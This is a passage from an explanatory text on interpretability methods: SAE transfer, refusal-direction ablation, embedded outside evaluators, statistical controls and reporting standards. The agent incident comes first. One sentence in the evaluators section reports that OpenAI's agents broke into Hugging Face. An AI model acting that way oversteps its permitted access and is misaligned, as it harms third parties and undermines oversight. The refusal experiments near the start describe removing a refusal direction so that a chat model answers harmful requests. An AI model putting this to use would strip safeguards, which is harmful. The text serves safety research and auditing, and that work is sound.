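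The SAEs still reconstructed the chat models' activations fairly well, but with different latents. Galichin and colleagues found that the sets of active latents had a Jaccard index of only 0.1 to 0.5 on tokens where the base and chat models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13% to 17% of all tokens. A label based on when a latent activates in the base model may therefore be wrong for the chat model.

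They then tested whether the choice of latents mattered for refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They picked the 64 latents in the chat model that responded most strongly to harmful requests compared with harmless ones, then picked 64 in the base model by the same rule. Only five latents were in both sets. They used each set to approximate the chat model's known refusal direction as closely as possible, and removed that approximation from the chat model's activations as the model answered harmful requests.

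| Source of the 64 latents | Cosine with refusal direction | Safe answers after removal | Refusals of harmless requests after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model's activations | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| Base model's activations | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

Without intervention, nearly all answers to harmful requests were safe. Removing the approximation built from the chat model's latents made the model comply about as often as removing the true direction did. Both sets of latents came from the same SAE, so the difference comes from which model's activations were used to select them.

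Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning produces refusal by changing when existing features activate. Their experiment only partly supports this. The better approximation had a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction, so it captured about a quarter of that direction's squared length (0.51² ≈ 0.26), and the rest could include features that the base model's SAE lacks. They also fitted the approximation to a direction they had already computed from the chat model, so the procedure could not have located refusal in a chat model whose activations were unavailable.

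Before relying on a transferred result, a researcher should make these checks on the target model:

1. Confirm the model's version, tokenizer, chat format and system prompt, and note how they differ from those in the original experiment.
2. Run the original prompts and check that the behaviour occurs at a similar rate.
3. Measure an SAE's reconstruction error on the text and token positions where the behaviour occurs, since a good average can hide a failure there.
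4. Select and label latents using the target's own activations.
5. Remove or patch the proposed feature or circuit, and compare the effect with that of a random direction or a random circuit of the same size.

With text access, she can complete only the second check and part of the first, so the account of the mechanism remains a hypothesis about the target, even if the evidence for it is strong in the model it came from.

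### Why owners limit access

Leaked weights could help a competitor or make the model easier to misuse. Details of training methods are trade secrets, and recorded conversations contain customers' private information.

Casper and colleagues propose several ways to reduce these risks. An auditor could develop tests on mock versions of the model and data, then have the owner run them on the real versions. She could also work in a secure room at the company, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Contracts could borrow rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest from financial auditing. Casper and colleagues add that auditors may be less of a risk than employees, whom rival developers regularly try to recruit.

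Even if the weights stay on the owner's computers, a user could reconstruct them from certain results, such as the products of weights and activations. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process in which the owner can object to a specific request and someone else decides whether to allow it. For a circuit study, this would be better than a blanket ban on reading activations, because the researcher would know which edges she had been unable to test.

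### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a model shortly before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that pre-release tests could not have caught this incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three outside researchers who then investigated had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

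On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access". On October 15, Anthropic announced its first arrangement at the highest of its three levels of access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Evaluators at the lowest level need Anthropic's approval to publish.

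OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes the terms and concludes that they fall well short of Altman's pledge.

| Evaluator | Main access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, much as for risk assessment staff | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
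| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Other runs are outside the first assessment |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and flagged behaviour | Four months, with restrictions on staff interviews |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and their results | Six weeks, with no public results about internal-only models |
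| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, including during training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Goodfire is the only one of OpenAI's four assessors whose stated task is interpretability. It plans to publish some of what it learns, but to judge its claims about features, outsiders will need to know which layers, prompts and checkpoints it could choose for itself. At Anthropic, the restriction on model architecture could matter more for circuit tracing than for behavioural tests, because tracing a circuit requires knowing which components can read from which.

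In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, objects that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal messages and that the company approves in advance which staff they may talk to. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

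Payment is another concern. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, its first named embedded evaluator, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Even an evaluator who sees the evidence may be unable to publish it. In November, METR used internal data that Anthropic had provided under an earlier, separate arrangement to report that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so readers had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder,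 defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that withholding them made METR's work harder to check.

Evaluators can still tell readers where evidence is missing. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluators saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its report, and they tried to mark each conclusion that relied on unpublished evidence. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI allows it to list the questions it could not assess and explain how redactions affect its conclusions. If an interpretability report did the same for inaccessible layers, prompts and checkpoints, readers could tell whether the researchers had looked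 for a feature and not found it, or had been unable to look.

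## Checking a finding with controls and fresh data

Even a researcher with full access to a model can mistake chance for a finding. Suppose she tests 10,000 SAE latents to see which ones predict refusal, and none actually do. At the 1% significance level, about 100 will pass by chance. If she retests those 100 on independent data at the same level, about one will pass again.

Now suppose the dictionary also contains 20 relevant latents, and each test detects a relevant latent 80% of the time. The first test returns about 16 relevant latents and 100 irrelevant ones, so about 86% of the findings are false. The retest leaves about 13 relevant latents and one irrelevant one, so it removes nearly all the false findings but also loses about three real ones.

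Choosing latents and measuring their effects on the same data also exaggerates those effects. Suppose the researcher ablates each latent and measures the change in the logit difference with a standard error of 0.1. Among 10,000 latents with no effect, the largest measured change will be about 0.39. On fresh data, the measured change for that latent will average zero. Real effects are overestimated too. If she keeps only latents with a measured change above 0.23, a latent with a true effect of 0.2 passes 38% of the time, and when it passes, its average measurement is 0.30.

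A researcher who cannot collect more data can use a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 10,000 latents has to pass at one in a million. This keeps the chance of even one false finding below 1%, but it misses many weak effects. A less strict approach limits the expected share of false findings among those selected. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied this approach to 512 latents in a sentiment task with a limit of 10%, and selected 129, of which about 13 could be false. The 10% guarantee relies on modelling the latents with a normal distribution, which is a rough fit for quantities that are often exactly zero. Neither method corrects for bias in the sample.

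### Discovery, selection and final test

A safer design divides the data into three sets. The researcher reads examples from the first set and proposes latents or circuits. She uses the second to compare these candidates and choose the circuit size, threshold and kind of ablation. She then writes down the claim and what would count against it, and runs the final test once on the third set.

A researcher who uses a second set of prompts to choose among candidate circuits needs a third set for the final test. Suppose 20 circuits all have a true faithfulness of 0.80, and her measurements have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.03. On average, the circuit that scores best on the selection set will score about 0.86 there and 0.80 on the final set. Circuits tested on the same prompts share some of their error, so the exaggeration is usually smaller. If she changes the circuit after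 seeing the final result, the third set has become selection data and she needs another.

The sets should not share documents or templates. Suppose a researcher has 20 conversations, ten of which end in refusal, and by chance five of those ten and none of the others are about chemistry. A latent for chemistry will seem to predict refusal. If she splits the data by token, all three sets will contain tokens from the same five conversations, so the latent will seem to predict refusal in the final test too. Splitting by conversation puts different conversations in each set, so the coincidence is unlikely to recur in a final set of reasonable size. Ideally, the SAE should not have been trained on the documents in the final set.

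For the Mary-and-John task, the researcher could put five of the 15 templates in each set. A circuit that works only with the wordings used to find it would then fail the final test. Putting every template in every set would hide this failure. A thousand prompts from five templates represent only five wordings, so she should report the result for each template. Neither holding templates back nor redrawing them tests the circuit on wordings outside the original 15.

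Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, used 7,063 prompts to choose latents and a separate 1,755 to measure their effects. They found that the selection rule has to match the claim. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the top latent in an activation-based ranking hardly changed this probability, while ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

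They picked that example after seeing the results, but the wider pattern was similar. Across four model-SAE pairs, sets of latents chosen by estimated intervention effect had larger average ablation effects on held-out prompts than sets chosen by correlation. Replicating a correlation on fresh data doesn't establish an ablation effect, so a claim about ablation needs a final ablation test. The choice of measure also matters. Geng and colleagues showed that the circuit with the higher faithfulness score can behave worse on held-out prompts.

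### Counting the settings tried

Every analysis setting a researcher tries is another chance to find a good result. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran circuit discovery for the Mary-and-John task on GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings, all drawn from published software. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers contributed most and how many components were involved.

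Of the 7,561 combinations that produced a statement, 48% led to the conclusion that the behaviour came mainly from early layers, and 44% that it came mainly from late layers. Two combinations chosen at random produced different statements 73% of the time. Holding the sample of prompts fixed lowered this rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a bootstrap under any one combination would not have revealed the disagreement.

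The 73% is probably higher than two careful researchers would get. Some published settings are worse than others, and a disagreement between a good setting and a poor one is less worrying. The rule for deciding whether a circuit was adequate also discarded most results under three of the four evaluation measures, so about half of the remaining combinations used the fourth. Mahale studied only one model and one task. Still, a reader who sees one diagram cannot tell which of these statements another reasonable analysis would have supported. Researchers can help by choosing their settings before the final test and listing the ones they tried.

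### Randomised networks

A negative control is a case in which the researcher knows that what she is looking for is absent. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis did not correct for the number of places tested in the salmon's brain, so it found some that seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures.

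*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with a BERT network whose weights are random. When the network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some directions of variation in its activations correlated with sentiment at the 5% level, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance. A correction for multiple tests would probably remove the correlations, but checking the probe's result requires a different comparison.

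They propose running the whole analysis on *B* randomised networks as well as the trained one, and calculating

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.01. At the 5% level, about one random network in 20 will still pass the test.

In a comparison with 100 randomised versions of BERT, no layer of the trained model predicted sentiment significantly better than the random networks did, although every layer did much better than guessing. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. BERT may still represent sentiment. The researchers averaged the activations over each sentence, and even a random network can preserve some information about which words the sentence contained, so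 a probe can use a word like "awful" to predict sentiment even when the network is untrained. The comparison measures how much BERT's training added to the probe's accuracy, and for sentiment this was too little to distinguish from the variation among random networks.

A third experiment kept the trained token vectors of Pythia-160M and randomised only the later blocks. The token vectors for place names already predicted about 45% of the variance in the places' coordinates. Passing them through random blocks lowered this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained model ended about 25 standard deviations above the randomised versions, but the improvement was modest. The number of standard deviations is large partly because the randomised versions differed little from one another.

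### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same control to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights, then had a language model label 100 latents from each SAE. To score a label, the same model read passages with some tokens marked and judged whether the latent was active on those tokens.

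In many settings, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. The difference between them was clearer in the smallest models. In another control, the researchers replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared, and scores fell almost to chance. The scoring method can therefore detect meaningless latents, but it often can't show whether a latent reflects training.

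In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of distinct tokens, while in random networks, latents in every layer tended to respond to one token or a few. A label such as "the word *file*" is easy to write and score, which helps explain the high scores for random networks.

The latents from random networks are not mere artefacts, because text has structure that a random network can preserve. Suppose that a token's vector is x = Dz, where z is a long list of properties, most of them zero, and D turns them into a shorter vector. Multiplying by random weights W gives

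Wx = (WD)z

The same few properties are active, and only their directions have changed. An SAE that recovers z from Wx captures something real about both the text and the activations. A reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* similarly calls it unsurprising that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model.

This explanation may be incomplete. When Heap and colleagues passed unstructured noise through a small random network, the output was almost as easy to represent sparsely as the output from structured data. Some of the apparent structure may therefore come from the network's architecture, but they leave open whether the data or the architecture matters more in transformers. Either way, a good label is weak evidence of learned computation. A researcher who claims that a latent reflects learned computation should check whether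 an SAE trained on a randomised copy of the network has a latent with the same activations.

Researchers can also randomise the SAE instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed either the encoder or the decoder directions at random values and trained the rest. In a third version, they trained the decoder directions but kept each one's cosine with its starting direction at 0.8 or above. These baselines scored close to ordinary SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting concepts with a few latents (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72).

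The third version is less random than it sounds. When a direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point, training can freely choose the component that makes up 36% of its squared length. Training also adjusted the encoder, which determines when each latent activates. The close scores therefore do not show that ordinary SAEs learn nothing, but a score of 0.90 alone is not enough to support a new SAE design.

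### Shuffled labels and random circuits

Shuffling the labels tests whether a method would find something regardless of the labels. The researcher has to repeat the entire search on the shuffled labels, including the choice of the best candidate. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), the labels came in matched pairs, and each of 99 trials swapped the labels within each pair with probability one half. The real result had an adjusted p of 0.01, the lowest that 99 trials allow. The study applied the test only where both the selection and evaluation data had at least eight pairs, since fewer pairs allow too few different shuffles.

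Random groupings of the data serve the same purpose. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) reports a clustering score of 0.191, the best from four groups of examples. Taking the best of four raises the score even if the groups are meaningless, so the study also divided the same examples at random ten times and took the best group each time. The random scores averaged 0.085 and never exceeded 0.151. The study reports a zero probability of matching the real score by chance, but with only ten random divisions, the formula above gives 1/11, or 9%. Running more divisions would settle the matter and take little compute.

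The natural control for a circuit is a random circuit of the same size. Shi and colleagues built theirs from random paths that run from the input to the output, because isolated random edges could carry no information and would make too weak a control. They removed each of four published circuits from its model and compared the damage with that from removing random circuits of the same size. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could include the published circuit's own edges, removing the circuit for documenting Python functions no longer did more damage than removing random circuits.

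Random circuits must be exactly the same size as the discovered circuits they are compared with, or the comparison can give the opposite result. When Mahale pooled circuits of all sizes, statements from discovered circuits disagreed more often than statements from random ones (73% against 68%). But a random circuit with 1,000 edges or more touches every component in GPT-2 small, so the rule always gives it the same statement. Among circuits of equal size, statements from discovered circuits disagreed less often (27% against 42%). Random circuits should also contain the same types of component. If a discovered circuit consists mostly of MLP blocks and the random ones mostly of attention heads, a difference may arise only because MLP blocks matter more.

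| Negative control | What beating it supports |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The activations are related to the label |
| All weights random | Training contributed to the result |
| Later blocks random, trained token vectors kept | Training of the later blocks contributed |
| Random circuit of equal size and type | These connections matter more than others like them |

### Models with a known mechanism

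A method can also miss a mechanism that is present. Researchers measure this with a positive control, a model whose mechanism they know because they built it in. For example, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules.

Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. Because the program specifies each step, the researcher knows the true circuit. The two circuits that passed all of Shi and colleagues' strict tests came from Tracr. One reverses a sequence, and the other computes the share of tokens that are the letter *x*. These results show that a circuit can pass the tests, which makes the other circuits' failures more informative.

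Compiled weights look unlike those of a trained network, so *InterpBench* (2024) trains new transformers to follow the compiled ones. The training requires that swapping a component's activation between two inputs change the output as the same swap would in the compiled model. The benchmark contains 85 such models, plus one trained on a simplified version of Wang and colleagues' circuit for the Mary-and-John task. This additional model has six layers, four heads per layer and a 64-dimensional residual stream.

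Known circuits let researchers count missing and extra edges, as in the tests by Yin and colleagues. Knowing the true circuit also revealed the cases in which an altered circuit scored higher on faithfulness than the true one.

Researchers can plant features as well as circuits. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and the correct level of sparsity. When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, yet explained about 67% of the variance. The TopK result shows that the data contained enough information to recover the features, so the other SAEs failed because of their design or training.

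When some features were much rarer than others, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. This directly supports the earlier argument that reconstruction can look good even when rare features are missing.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, includes ordinary language models. Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so the benchmark has to score a circuit by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour, and the problems with faithfulness apply to these scores too. It also tests whether a method can locate variables that researchers already know affect the answer. Its results support gradient-based attribution methods but cast doubt on whether SAEs help locate known variables.

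A method that succeeds on small models built with a planted mechanism may not work on large trained ones. The planted mechanism usually has the form the method is designed to find, such as a short path through a few components. The built model may also have only one task, little superposition and no backup heads. False edges also increase with model size. A method that wrongly includes 0.5% of irrelevant edges adds about one false edge in a model with 200 edges, but about 160 in GPT-2 small, far more than the number of edges in a true circuit of 25 edges.

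Failure is often more informative than success, since a method that misses a simple planted circuit is unlikely to find a complicated natural one. There are exceptions, because real features may have regularities that random artificial directions lack, and an SAE could exploit them.

### A reporting list

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state which behaviour and inputs they are explaining, how uncertain the result is, which controls it outperformed, and which alternative explanations remain. The nine items below apply that advice to partial observation.

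In a hypothetical paper, a researcher claims, "Latent 812 detects harmful requests and makes the model refuse them." The researcher searched 16,000 latents in an open chat model for the one that best separated 500 harmful requests from 500 harmless ones. Ablating latent 812 on the same harmful requests lowered the refusal rate from 96% to 60%.

| Item | What to look for | The invented paper |
|---|---|---|
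| Target population | Every input the claim covers | "Harmful requests", in any language or format |
| Sampling rule | Where the inputs came from and who chose them | Single English requests from one public list |
| Components omitted | Layers, positions and activity left unexplained | All layers except one, and the SAE's reconstruction error |
| Access held | Weights, activations, training data, checkpoints | Weights and activations only |
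| Choices tried | Number of candidates and settings | 16,000 latents, four SAE sizes, three kinds of ablation |
| Stability | Results with other seeds and samples | A similar latent in two of three further SAEs |
| Controls | Random networks, labels, latents or circuits | None |
| Fresh-data result | A final test that played no part in any choice | None |
| Known failures | Inputs on which the claim is false | Also active on news reports about crime |

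Suppose the researcher fills the two gaps with 400 harmful requests from three other sources. Ablating latent 812 lowers the refusal rate from 94% to 81%, while ablating equally active random latents lowers it by 2 points on average. The effect of ablating latent 812 has shrunk from 36 points to 13. Selection and the change of source may both have contributed to this drop, and testing unused requests from the original list would help separate them.

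The evidence supports the claim that, in this model, latent 812 contributes to the refusal of single English requests. Ablating it lowered the refusal rate by 13 percentage points on requests from three new sources. The evidence doesn't support the description "detects harmful requests", because the latent also responds to harmless news and nobody measured how many harmful requests it misses. "Makes the model refuse" is also too strong, because the model still refuses 81% of requests without the latent.
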